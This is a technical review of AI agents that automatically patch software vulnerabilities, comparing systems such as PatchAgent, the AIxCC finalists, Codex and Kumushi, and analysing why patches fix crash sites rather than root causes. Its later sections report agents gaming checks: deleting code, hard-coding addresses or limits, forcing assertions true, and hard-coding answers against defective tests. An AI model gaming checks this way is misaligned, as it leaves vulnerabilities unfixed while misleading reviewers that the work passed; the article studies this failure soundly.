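| San2Patch | 27 recent vulnerabilities | Replay of one reproducer, project tests | 63% |
| PatchAgent, Claude 3 Opus | 178 vulnerabilities in 30 programs | Build, replay, functional tests, leak check | 84.8% |
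| PatchAgent, five models combined | The same 178 | The same | 92.1% |
| CodeRover-S, o3-mini | 588 past OSS-Fuzz bugs | Build, replay | 61.1% |
| CodeRover-S, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A random 30% of the 588 | Build, replay | 71.8% |

The table is a poor guide to which design is best. PatchAgent scored higher than CodeRover-S under a stricter oracle, but on different bugs, with different models and with many more attempts. Its 92 percent is also the share of bugs fixed by at least one of the five models.

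In the two CodeRover-S rows, changing the model from o3-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate on the smaller sample by about ten percentage points. Adding the call graph, type information and feedback raised it by five. Neither gain proves that more repairs were correct, since Zhang and colleagues inspected 88 of the accepted Gemini patches and judged 40 correct.

Most of these bugs are also old, so the developers' fixes may be in the models' training data. Shen and colleagues measured how closely patches for 300 known bugs resembled the developers' fixes. On average, 25 percent of the agents' patches were near copies, compared with 11 percent when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate context. The researchers suspect that seeing more of the code helps the models recall the fix. It may also help them work out the same fix themselves, especially when the natural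 repair is a short bounds check, so the similarity measure can't be used to tell whether a model remembered a fix or worked it out.

Results on newer bugs suggest that memorized fixes explain only part of the agents' success. PatchAgent, using a model whose training data ended in 2023, produced accepted patches for 8 of 10 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. CodeRover-S produced accepted patches for 73.3 percent of 45 unfixed OSS-Fuzz bugs, again judged only by replaying the crash reproducer. Developers had merged five of its patches into four projects by the time the study appeared.

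### The pipeline the AIxCC finalists shared

The largest test of autonomous repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching planted vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* notes that a patch could earn 6 points and a newly found vulnerability earned 2.

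Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, examined the code of all seven systems and found the same pipeline in each:

loop([analyse the root cause] → generate → validate) → remove duplicates → submit

The brackets mark an optional step. All seven systems gave the model the sanitizer's report, let it search the code, told it about failed patches, and checked each patch by building the program and replaying at least one crashing input. All but BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. The main differences are listed below in order of final score.

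| System | Patching design | Separate root-cause step | Crashing inputs replayed while patching | Crashing inputs replayed before submission | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Eight different agents | Yes | 1 | All | A model judges the patch |
| Buttercup | Four agents with separate roles | Yes | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None |
| RoboDuck | One agent writes patches, another answers its questions about the code | Yes | All | All | None |
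| FuzzingBrain | One agent design, 23 strategies | No | 1 | Up to 5 | A model's judgement and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches written without a reproducer |
| Artiphishell | A full agent and a simpler one-shot patcher | Yes | Up to 20 per bug | Up to 20 per bug | A model's judgement and 5 minutes of fuzzing |
| BugBuster | One agent, 16 configurations | No | All | All | None |
| Lacrosse | One workflow that moves from cheap to expensive models | No | 1 | 1 | None |

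A system that replayed "all" inputs replayed only those it had at the time. A fuzzer often finds many inputs that trigger the same bug, so four systems avoided duplicate submissions by looking for the smallest set of patches that stopped every known crash.

The systems also varied in what else they gave the model. Five built an index of the code for looking up names, four ran a debugger or recorded which lines the program executed, and three included the bytes of the crashing input. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes patched suspected bugs before they had an input that triggered them. They submitted a limited number of these patches and held them back until later, because they could not replay a crashing input, which is half of the basic oracle.

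The final scores are a poor measure of these choices, because the AIxCC study attributes most of the gap between teams to stability. Atlantis won with 392.8 points to Buttercup's 219.4. The performance of Buttercup and RoboDuck dropped partway through the final, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Atlantis also had trouble with large builds. One of its agents could patch a bug in Wireshark, a network analyser, when run alone, but in the final the build used up most of the 30 minutes that Atlantis allowed for each vulnerability.

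### Running several agents together

Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, wrote six of its eight patching agents and used existing tools, Aider and SWE-agent, for the other two. Some of the agents followed fixed workflows and others chose their own steps. The team also trained a small model to find code that the agents would need. For a semifinal bug in the web server nginx, adding two type definitions to the prompt had raised the number of patches that compiled from 5 of 20 to 18 of 20.

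*PatchIsland* applies the same approach to continuous fuzzing, where new crashes keep arriving from many projects. Several kinds of agent attempt each repair, so if one fails on a project, another may still succeed. The system removes duplicates in two phases so that agents don't fix the same bug repeatedly and developers don't receive the same repair several times.

There is good evidence that agents fail on different bugs. In PatchAgent's trial, Claude 3 Opus fixed seven bugs that none of the other four models could, and three of those four each fixed at least one bug that no other model did. How much an ensemble gains from this depends on how it chooses among the agents' patches. Atlantis stopped as soon as any agent's patch passed validation, so it could accept a wrong patch if that one passed first. Artiphishell kept every candidate and ranked them by how many crashing inputs they stopped.

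Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests another way of choosing a patch. After several agents had patched the same bug, another agent compared the patches that had passed the build, replay and tests, and picked one. It was told only that the patches had passed and might still be wrong. With three to ten candidates, it nearly always selected more correct patches than the best single agent produced, as judged by human reviewers, and otherwise tied with it. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. Team Atlanta suggests that a model can recognize a clean repair more easily when comparing it with a patch that only suppresses the crash.

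### Specialised systems against general-purpose agents

Xu and colleagues compared Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with three systems built for security repair on 19 Java bugs from AIxCC. All four systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received the code change that had introduced each bug. A bug counted as fixed if the patch stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Claude Code fixed 16 bugs, a specialised single agent fixed 13, a fixed workflow 10 and a multi-agent system 8.

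The sample is small, and the specialised designs were partly the researchers' own reconstructions. With GPT-5, the multi-agent system fixed 13 bugs and the other two specialised designs fixed 12 each, so the results don't suggest that more agents are better or worse in general. Claude Code also used more tokens than most of the alternatives, typically 100,000 to 370,000 for each bug it fixed. The specialised single agent with GPT-5 never used more than 72,000.

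Team Atlanta compared general-purpose agents on all 63 planted AIxCC vulnerabilities, 40 of them in C. After each failure, the agents received the error output and could try again, up to three attempts. By manual review, the best of ten agent-model combinations correctly fixed about 45 bugs and the weakest about 36. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent, which usually changed the result by only a few patches. GitHub's Copilot did better with Claude Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's own Claude Code did. Each combination ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

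PatchBench compares repair systems on 213 C and C++ bugs whose repair lies outside the functions on the crash stack. Shen and colleagues ran the top three AIxCC systems, Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent. The table gives two results for each system. The first is for replaying the original reproducer. The second is for a stricter check, which also requires that related crashes stop, benign inputs give the right output and the project's tests pass.

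| Agent | Model | Stops the original crash | Passes the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
| Atlantis | Both | 92.0% | 48.4% |

With the same model, Codex and OpenHands clearly beat Buttercup and RoboDuck. The result for Atlantis is less clear, because it did worse than the three leading general-purpose agents but slightly better than OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8. Atlantis also had a budget of up to $20 per bug, while the others had $5.

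Shen and colleagues blame designs that made sense for weaker models. Team Atlanta built several of Atlantis's agents for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. One of them, Martian, may change only one function per patch, and another, MultiRetrieval, rewrites its entire patch from a fixed template at every attempt. Such rules compensated for older models' poor planning, but they waste a newer model's budget and keep it from exploring the code. Buttercup's code-retrieval agent failed to find relevant code for 23.5 percent of the bugs, so the system wrote no patch for them. RoboDuck ended its run if it could not apply a patch and had no earlier one in place, and it also let the model give up when the model's confidence was low.

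These failures are faults in particular programs, and a newer specialised design might avoid them. *Prism* (2026) divides the work among teams of agents and combines top-down exploration of the code's structure with searches for specific items. It fixed more AIxCC bugs than the systems its developers compared it with. Xu and colleagues point out that two prominent industrial agents, CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark, are proprietary, which hides the design choices that a comparison would need to test.

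Nearly all of the general-purpose agents' measured lead over the older systems in PatchBench arose because they stopped the original crash more often. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex passed the stricter check on 61 percent of the bugs whose original crash it stopped, OpenHands on 59 percent, Buttercup on 59 percent and RoboDuck on 64 percent. These similar rates do not prove that the patches were equally good, because the bugs that Buttercup and RoboDuck managed may have been easier.

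## Fixing the crash site or the root cause

Codex stopped the original crash on nearly every bug in PatchBench, but 81 of its patches failed the stricter check. Shen and colleagues classified 41 of these as incomplete guards near the reported error, such as a bounds check, a null check, a larger buffer or an early return. The share was about the same for Claude Code. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it, but other crashing inputs could still carry the same malformed values into different arrays.

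### Why the crash stack attracts edits

A crash stack shows where the program used a bad value. The function that produced the value may have already returned and so be missing from the stack, as in the WASM3 bug. For heap errors, the allocation stack can include that function, but only if it was in the call chain that allocated the block.

The agent starts with an exact line number for the symptom but often has no location for the cause. A guard at that line is short, requires little knowledge of the rest of the program and usually passes when the crash reproducer is rerun.

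The crash stack is also a reasonable place to start. The developers' fix is on the crash stack for 208 of the 300 bugs that Shen and colleagues used from SEC-bench, a public benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities. In an older study of Firefox crashes, cited in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026), the share was roughly 60 percent.

### An argument-packing bug in mruby

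mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, compiles a program to bytecode, which a virtual machine then executes. The compiler and the virtual machine share a rule for passing arguments. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each in its own register. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in one register. The virtual machine uses the argument count to decide which layout to expect.

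CVE-2022-1276 is a mistake in the compiler's half of this rule. It affects assignments to part of an object, written with arguments in square brackets. If one of these is a keyword argument, it takes up one slot and the assigned value takes up another. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 positional arguments, but one line compares their number with 14. Shen and colleagues trace what happens with exactly 13:

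1. The total is 13 + 1 + 1 = 15, so the arguments should be in an array.
2. The compiler uses the wrong limit and leaves them in separate registers.
3. The virtual machine sees a count of 15 and expects an array in the first register.
4. It treats the first argument as a pointer to an array and reads out of bounds, and ASan stops the program.

By then the compiler has finished, so the crash stack does not include the faulty function. mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the crash site, in the virtual machine, that the first register holds an array, and the reproducer no longer crashed.

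The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent guarded only one. A similar assignment to part of an array, rather than part of a string, still reads out of bounds.

The guard can also fail in the routine that has it. If the first argument is an array, the check succeeds, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list. The assignment then runs with the wrong arguments and can give a wrong result without crashing.

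### A missing attribute in CPython

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar patch to CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Python's `ast` module represents source code as a tree of nodes. Its specification requires every node class to have a `_fields` attribute, which names the node's children. The reproducer deletes this attribute, then creates a node.

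The function that sets up new nodes, `ast_type_init`, treated the `_fields` attribute as optional. When the attribute was missing, the function continued with a null pointer, and the program crashed in `PySequence_Contains`. The generated patch added a null check at the top of `PySequence_Contains`, but that general-purpose function, which CPython uses to test whether a sequence contains an item, was already correct. The developers made the lookup in `ast_type_init` mandatory, so that creating an invalid node fails immediately.

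Yu and colleagues collected 1,250 generated patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests but failed the new test that the developers had written for their fix. The patches came from three repair tools working on 209 bugs. In 515 of the patches, or 41 percent, the tool had edited a different function from the one the developers changed.

Yu and colleagues treat all 515 patches as having missed the root cause. That rule is crude, since a bug can reasonably be fixed in more than one place. But these patches had also failed a test of the program's behaviour, so there is evidence against them besides their location.

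### Measuring the distance from crash to fix

Shen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the patches Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote on SEC-bench changed a function on the crash stack. For the 92 bugs that developers fixed outside the stack, 64 percent of the patches still changed a function on it and stopped the crash. These figures imply a rate of about 88 percent for the other 208 bugs, so Codex was somewhat less likely to edit the stack when the developers' fix was elsewhere.

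These percentages measure a tendency rather than the share of patches that are wrong. A patch may change other functions as well as one on the stack, and the developers' patch is an imperfect guide to the root cause. For example, a public dataset listed a commit as the fix for a bug in the graphics library Skia, but the commit only changed how the program decoded the fuzzer's input. The saved reproducer no longer triggered the bug, even though the bug was still in the code.

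For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues discarded bugs with such false fixes. They also required some distance between the real fix and the crash. To measure it, they ran the reproducer and recorded two call stacks, one when the program first reached a function that the developers' patch affects and one at the crash. If *F*ₚ is the set of functions in the first stack and *F*₍c₎ the set in the second, their overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

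ρ = |*F*ₚ ∩ *F*₍c₎| / |*F*ₚ ∪ *F*₍c₎|

The overlap ρ is the number of functions that appear in both stacks divided by the number that appear in at least one. PatchBench accepts a bug only if ρ is at most 1/2.

In the image reader, the fix belongs in `new_row`. When the program enters `new_row`, the stack holds `new_row`, `read_row` and the fuzz target. At the crash, ignoring ASan's own copying function, it holds `read_row` and the fuzz target. The two stacks share two of their three distinct functions, so ρ = 2/3 and PatchBench would reject the bug.

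If the program instead crashed later, while drawing the image, the stack would contain `draw_row`, `draw_image` and the fuzz target. Only the fuzz target would be in both stacks, out of five functions in all, so ρ would be 1/5 and PatchBench would accept the bug.

ρ depends on how function calls nest. If a program does all its work ten calls deep, the two stacks share those ten callers, so ρ can be high even when the fault and the crash are in unrelated code.

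### Kumushi: evidence from many crashes

To find out why PatchAgent fails, Wang and colleagues ran it ten times on each bug in a set. It never fixed 24 of the bugs. For 9 of them, it failed to find or examine the place where the developers had made their fix. For another 9, the model looked at the right line, read more code and then edited something else. For the last 6, it stayed on the right line but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Putting more code in the prompt might not have helped with the second group.

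Their own agent, Kumushi, tries to find the relevant functions before the model starts:

1. For 12 hours, a fuzzer alters the reproducer and keeps the changed inputs that still crash the program. These tend to trigger the same bug by different routes.
2. Kumushi replays each crashing input and records every function that the program enters. It adds functions that a static analysis connects to the crash stack through calls or variables.
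3. It removes fuzz targets and standard library functions, scores the rest, and puts the top 20 in the prompt with their source code.
4. The model explores and edits the code until a patch builds, stops the original crash and passes the existing tests.

The score combines several kinds of evidence. Kumushi groups related evidence, so that a function named in both the allocation stack and the free stack does not get full credit twice. Within a group *f*, with weights *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … for the evidence found, the score is:

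*s*₍f₎ = min(*c*₍f₎, *w*₁ + α(*w*₂ + *w*₃ + …))

Here α is a discount and *c*₍f₎ is the most the group can contribute. The groups then combine as if they were independent:

*s* = 1 − the product of (1 − *s*₍f₎) over all groups.

Wang and colleagues give an example for a use-after-free. The crash stack has weight 0.85, the free stack 0.90 and the allocation stack 0.65. The free and allocation stacks form a memory group, with α = 0.25 and a cap of 0.95. A function on all three stacks gets 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 1.06 for the memory group, which the cap reduces to 0.95. Its total is 1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9925. A function only on the free and allocation stacks scores 0.95, and one only on the crash stack scores 0.85. So a function that freed the memory and returned long before the crash can outrank the function that crashed.

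Wang and colleagues tested Kumushi on the 178 bugs from the PatchAgent study, with GPT-5.2 as the model for every tool. To pass, a patch had to stop the original crash, pass the project's tests and prevent crashes on all the crashing inputs found in 12 hours of fuzzing. Kumushi produced such patches for 152 bugs, Codex for 153 and PatchAgent for 128.

Human reviewers tended to prefer Kumushi's patches to Codex's. Three raters judged each patch without knowing which tool had written it. They decided that 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (85 percent) fixed the root cause, compared with 119 of Codex's 153 (78 percent), but that gap could be due to chance. On the 144 bugs that both tools had patched, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065). Codex's patches included 13 guards at the crash site and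 Kumushi's included 7.

The trial does not show that the ranking caused the improvement, because Kumushi's prompt also contained guidelines on writing a good fix, which Codex did not get. Wang and colleagues did not test the ranking and the guidelines separately. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, excluding fuzzing, compared with $0.86 for Codex. It also made unrelated edits more often.

One of their case studies suggests how a ranking could help. In libsndfile, an audio library, a decoder didn't check that the size of each data block fitted its loop, so a malformed file made it write past a buffer. Codex worked out the right check on the file's header, but after reading several more functions, it dropped most of that check and put bounds tests around the writes instead. The function that reads the header was at the top of Kumushi's list, and Kumushi's model added the check there.

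The result was the reverse for another bug in mruby's compiler. The compiler replaced a 2-byte instruction with a 3-byte one after it had set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine read data as an instruction. Kumushi's static analysis could not trace the crash through the bytecode buffer to the compiler, so Kumushi added a guard to the virtual machine. Codex wrote a small program to display the bytecode, noticed that the jump was off by one byte, and fixed the compiler.

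### VulDebugger: expected and observed values

Programmers often trace a wrong value by stopping the program in a debugger and checking where the value went wrong. *Agent That Debugs* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the tools to do this. Its agent, VulDebugger, can run the program to a chosen line and print any variable there. It also receives a condition, derived with ExtractFix's method, that must hold at the crash site. At each stop, the model is prompted to work out what the condition implies at that line and compare this with the actual values.

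The condition has to be in plain English. In an early trial, a formula required a variable to equal a certain constant, but GPT-4 read it as requiring the variable to differ from that constant and concluded that the faulty code was safe. VulDebugger therefore simplifies each formula and turns it into a sentence, for example that one variable should be less than another.

In CVE-2016-3623, a libtiff program divides by a variable that is zero, so the condition is that the variable must not be zero. The model found that the crashing function, `cvtRaster`, never sets the variable. It then checked the caller, `tiffcvt`, which doesn't set it either and where the value was already zero. It found the assignment one level further up, in `main`, and placed the fix between that line and the call to `tiffcvt`. All three functions are on the crash stack, so a count of patches that edit functions on the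 stack would include this one.

Liu and colleagues tested VulDebugger on 50 real vulnerabilities in C programs with GPT-4o, allowing three attempts per bug. The oracle only rebuilt the program and replayed the exploit. VulDebugger produced passing patches for 30 bugs, and 19 of those patches were equivalent to the developers'. AutoCodeRover, which reads code but has no debugger, produced passing patches for 14, of which 4 were equivalent. Without the conditions, VulDebugger produced passing patches for 22 bugs.

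It identified both the root cause and the place to fix it for 33 bugs, and its patches passed for 25 of them. It got both wrong for 7 bugs, but 2 of those patches still passed. The bugs were a favourable selection, because Liu and colleagues used only programs that compiled within two minutes and for which they could extract a condition.

A debugger can also mislead a model. In CVE-2016-10094, VulDebugger stopped at an `if` statement the first time the program reached it, but the crash happened on a later pass. The values at that point did not match the expected ones, and VulDebugger wrongly concluded that a pointer was uninitialised. The developers' fix changed a single comparison from `>=` to `>`.

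### ContraFix: failing runs against passing runs

VulDebugger gets its expected values from a formula, whereas ContraFix gets them from inputs that do not crash. ContraFix makes small changes to the reproducer that respect the file format, such as altering a size field in a video file, and sorts the results into those that trigger the same crash, those that trigger a different failure and those that pass. It then looks for a crashing input and a passing input that both reach the same point in the code as the original reproducer. Without this requirement, the passing input might be one that the program rejected before the faulty code ran.

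ContraFix inserts logging at a point that both the passing and the crashing input reach, runs both inputs and compares the recorded values. In CVE-2018-12248, a bug in mruby, a call with 62 arguments passed, while one with 63 reached the end of the virtual machine's stack. ContraFix therefore proposed that the program ensure there is enough stack space before it uses the registers. A guard that rejected calls with 63 arguments would also have stopped the crash.

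In its main trial, ContraFix attempted 200 SEC-bench bugs with GPT-5-mini. A patch passed if the program built, neither the original reproducer nor ContraFix's own crashing variants triggered the bug, and the benchmark's regression check succeeded. The model alone produced passing patches for 48.0 percent of the bugs on average. Adding ContraFix's comparison of runs raised this to 74.8 percent, and adding a memory of earlier repairs raised it to 91.8 percent.

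Those gains are in accepted patches, some of which are incorrect. *ContraFix* also reports a manual audit of one run, in which two reviewers judged 107 of 184 accepted patches correct (58 percent). They judged 47 of 150 correct (31 percent) for AgenticRepair, the strongest competitor, which used the larger GPT-5.2. The audit did not cover the versions of ContraFix without the comparison, so it does not show how much the comparison improved correctness.

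AgenticRepair's result also suggests that location is an unreliable measure of patch quality. Its patches covered all the files that the developers had changed for 82.5 percent of the bugs, slightly more often than ContraFix's did, but 54 percent of its accepted patches damaged valid behaviour. Its patches had more than twice as many separate edits as ContraFix's, so some were more likely to be in the right place.

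Comparing runs can also produce the wrong boundary. In OpenJPEG, an image library, ContraFix's patch required three fields of a file header to be on the same line. This blocked the malicious file, but the format allows the fields to be on separate lines, so the patched program rejected valid images.

| System | Extra evidence | Bugs and model | Accepted patches | Patches that passed human review |
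|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumushi | Functions that ran in many crashes | 178, GPT-5.2 | 152 | 129 fixed the root cause |
| VulDebugger | Expected and observed values in a debugger | 50, GPT-4o | 30 | 19 equivalent to the developers' fix |
| ContraFix | Values in failing and passing runs | 200, GPT-5-mini | 184 | 107 correct |

The last column does not rank the systems, because they were tested on different bugs with different models, and reviewers judged the patches by different standards. Requiring equivalence to the developers' fix excludes some correct repairs, while Kumushi's raters mainly asked whether a patch repaired the underlying defect.

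### When a guard at the crash site is the right fix

Many correct repairs are checks close to the crash. In CVE-2016-5321, a libtiff program looped over the samples in an image using an array with room for eight, and the reproducer had nine samples. The fix adds the array's limit to the loop's condition, in the same function that crashed. Bounds checks were the largest group among the patches that Wang and colleagues' raters accepted as root-cause fixes, accounting for 85 of 248.

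Two checks in the same place can also differ in quality. In one bug in the XML library libxml2, the parser hit an error and moved its reading position to an empty string. Another function then moved the position back by one, to before the start of the string, and a third function crashed when it read from there. Codex and Kumushi both patched the function that moved the position back. Codex's check worked only if the parser was already marked as finished, so the raters called it a symptom fix. Kumushi's check never let the position move before the start of the string, and the raters accepted it as a root-cause fix.

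A reviewer can judge a guard by looking for the earliest point where the program breaks one of its own rules. In the libtiff loop, that point is the access to the ninth element, so a check there repairs the fault. In CVE-2022-1276, the argument count and the registers already don't match before the virtual machine reads them, so a check in the virtual machine comes too late to correct the mismatch.

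The reviewer can then search for other code that depends on the same value. *ContraFix* describes a patch to the video program GPAC that added a check to one function that updates a table of samples. Other functions updated the same table and needed the same check.

Whether a patch is correct also depends on what the program should do with the crashing input. The assignment in CVE-2022-1276 is valid Ruby, so a patch that rejects it is wrong even if it prevents every crash. For the malformed audio file, libsndfile should return an error, and a check on the file's header makes it do so.

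Some late guards are awkward but pass all these tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' new tests and classed 12 percent as working but inferior, often because they caught a bad value late instead of preventing it. In one PHP bug, the interpreter looked for the stored value of a "virtual" property, which has none. The developers' fix made it skip virtual properties, while the generated patch added bounds checks around the lookup. Both prevented the crash, but the reason for the bounds checks would be harder for a later programmer to see.

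The mruby guard is inadequate even as a stopgap because it doesn't cover the whole vulnerability. Assigning to part of an array still triggers the out-of-bounds read.

Wang and colleagues suggest that software could flag patches that change only functions on the crash stack. The flag could help reviewers decide which patches to read first, but it would be a poor reason to reject a patch automatically, because developers often fix bugs in those functions too.

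## Ways a patch silences the crash without a repair

Some wrong patches delete the crashing code instead of adding a guard. One PatchBench bug is a buffer overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies the protocols in network traffic. Buttercup's patch deleted the block that extracts metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. The copy operations that had overflowed the buffer no longer ran, so the reproducer stopped crashing the program, but nDPI could no longer extract that metadata.

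### Deleting or disabling code

A patch can disable code without removing a line, for example by returning early or by making a condition always false. The replay then passes because the faulty code never runs. An existing test fails only if it uses the disabled feature.

In PHP's XML extension, one function used a pointer to a node before checking whether the node existed. The generated patch returned an error at the top when the node was missing, so the function's existing branch for that case, further down, could never run. To fit the developers' structure, the patch should have moved the faulty line inside the existing check. Yu and colleagues found this patch among the 1,250 that passed the old tests but failed the developers' new ones.

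Very small edits can have the same effect. Zhang, Park and colleagues reviewed AIxCC patches that had passed the build, the replay and the functional tests. The patches came from Claude Code and from MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's agents. In shadowsocks, a network proxy, an extra `break` made part of the encoding logic unreachable. In systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers, a patch introduced a leak by removing a call that releases memory.

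Deletion can also be the right repair. If a program frees the same block of memory twice, removing the second free may fix the bug. Some of the vulnerabilities planted for AIxCC were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and the correct patch removed them. A reviewer therefore has to know whether anyone needs the deleted code, which neither the crash report nor the replay can show.

Nobody seems to have counted how often current agents delete code. Shen and colleagues describe deletion as one of four recurring patterns in PatchBench's failures but don't give a number. Nearly all of GenProg's passing patches amounted to deletions, but GenProg could not write new code. An agent can nearly always write a guard instead, so its share of deletions is probably much lower.

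### Rejecting valid input

Other patches keep the feature but reject some valid inputs. PHP's `range` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which may be of different types. For example, `range(9.9, "0")` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The vulnerable version checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding their numerical type codes. Some mixed pairs had the same sum as two strings, so PHP read a number as a string and crashed.

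The developers replaced the sum with a separate test of each endpoint, which sends mixed pairs to the code for numbers. The generated patch kept the sum and added a check just before the crash site that raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. The patch stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but it made `range(9.9, "0")` end in an error. The developers' new test for the bug caught this because it runs that call and compares the output.

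A patch can reject far more than its author intended. CodeMechanic writes only one kind of patch, a temporary guard that ends the program when a pointer leaves its buffer. For one OSS-Fuzz bug it produced this guard:

```c
if (&s[i] < s || &s[i] >= (char *)s + i) {
    exit(0);
}
```

The buffer starts at `s` and has length `s_len`, so the guard should have compared the pointer with `s + s_len`. The model used `s + i` as the end instead. If `i` is negative, the first half of the condition is true, and otherwise the second half is. The program therefore exits every time it reaches this line. CodeMechanic's validation accepted the guard because it required only that the proposed range lie inside the real buffer. The replay also passed because the program exited without triggering a sanitizer error.

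Some patches accept the input but drop part of it without reporting an error, like the image-reader patch that stopped copying at the end of the buffer. In *CodeMechanic*'s manual audit, four accepted patches from PatchAgent and six from San2Patch discarded or cut short malformed input in this way. *CodeMechanic* still classified them as acceptable temporary protection because they behaved correctly on the input that the program expected. A user with a slightly damaged file might prefer an error message, which would reveal that data was missing.

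Over-rejection seems less common than guards that are too narrow. Shen and colleagues report that agents usually add checks that are "too narrow and PoC-specific". Among 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs, they found 3 that rejected too much and 15 that changed the wrong code. Yu and colleagues report a much larger figure, 680 of 1,250 failed patches, but it includes every patch that edited the right function and violated the program's specification, whether by refusing valid input or by returning the wrong result.

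### Special-casing the reproducer

A patch can also fit the reproducer so closely that it prevents few other crashes. In the mildest cases, it fixes the bug along only one path through the program. In libexif, which reads the data that cameras store in photographs, and in systemd, a memory-management function left a dangling pointer (a pointer to memory the program has already released). Agents handled the pointer in the code that called the function instead of correcting the function, so other callers could still hit the same bug.

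In the extreme version, the patch contains literal values from the crash, as when the image reader rejects rows of exactly 10 pixels. The clearest documented case is another CodeMechanic guard, shown here with shorter names:

```c
if (p < start || (char *)0x61d00000d1f0 > end)
    exit(0);
```

Here `p` is the pointer, and `start` and `end` mark the limits of its buffer. The long number is a memory address from the run that the model had examined in a debugger. The second comparison should have used `p` instead of that address. When the same input runs again in the same build, the program may well place its data at the same addresses, in which case the guard works. In another run the data can be elsewhere, and the guard might miss an overflow or end a harmless run.

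CodeMechanic prompts the model not to use absolute addresses. *CodeMechanic* reports that the model still occasionally used them, or used sizes from the observed run, but gives no count. The tool can't reject every guard that contains a constant, because correct guards also contain constants, such as the size of a data type.

Literal matching appears to be rare in crash repair. The failure analyses of patches from PatchBench, AIxCC, and Yu and colleagues describe no patch that compares the input with the reproducer's bytes. One likely reason is that an ordinary bounds check near the crash site usually stops the crash too and is easier to write.

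Agents sometimes hard-code answers when a correct solution cannot pass the tests. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests. Some tests rejected valid solutions and others contained wrong data. In 50 of 360 runs, the agent hard-coded an answer instead of computing it. On comparable problems with correct tests, agents almost never cheated in any way. The rate with defective tests is probably higher than it would be for models in general, because Gomez screened fourteen models and kept those that cheated in at least 8 percent of the screening runs.

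A crash reproducer rarely blocks an agent in this way, because a correct repair normally passes the replay. The exceptions are bugs like the Linux kernel crashes mentioned earlier, where the reproducer went on to trigger a second, older fault.

### Arbitrary limits

Some bugs hang the program instead of corrupting its memory. The fuzzer reports a timeout, and the replay passes if the program finishes within the time limit. An agent can make it pass by exiting the stuck loop after a fixed number of iterations.

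Suppose a document reader follows links from each page to the next, and a malformed file links its last page back to its first, making the reader loop forever. A proper repair would stop the reader when it reaches a page it has already visited. A cap of 1,000 pages also ends the loop, but it cuts off the end of any valid document longer than that. The project's tests probably don't include such a long document.

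Zhang, Park and colleagues call hard-coding a limit a common error in patches for AIxCC's timeout bugs, but they don't give a count. They name four bugs in Java programs. Three are in PDFBox, a library for PDF files, and one is in POI, which handles Microsoft Office files. In the POI bug, matching a regular expression could take an enormous number of steps.

These four bugs were also among the hardest in the competition to repair. None of the seven finalists correctly patched any of them, and neither did Claude Code or MultiRetrieval in the researchers' own trials. The researchers partly blame the timeout report, which gives only a rough location because the program may be anywhere in the loop when time runs out. That rough location is still enough for an agent to add a cap.

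Many parsers legitimately limit how deeply a file may nest its elements, because a file that exceeds the limit is more likely to be an attack than a real document. Such a limit should come from the file format or from a decision by the developers. A limit that an agent picked because it made the replay finish has no such basis, even if it allows every real file.

### Defeating the check that failed

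In the cases so far, the patch changes what the program does with its input. Yu and colleagues describe another group, which they call check circumvention, where the patch targets the check itself. They found it in 172 (10.1 percent) of the 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' new tests.

One form concerns assertions. An assertion is a statement that stops the program if a condition the programmer relied on turns out to be false. Forty of the 209 bugs in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, PVBench, are failed assertions that an input can reach. Some generated patches removed the assertion. Others changed a variable just before it so that the condition had to be true. In simplified form:

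```c
count = limit;             /* added by the patch */
assert(count <= limit);
```

The reproducer no longer stops the program at that line, but whatever made `count` wrong is still unfixed, and later code now works with an invented value. If the program had relied on the assertion to prevent an invalid memory access, removing it could turn a controlled stop into memory corruption. Older repair tools produced a similar result when they deleted libtiff's overflow check.

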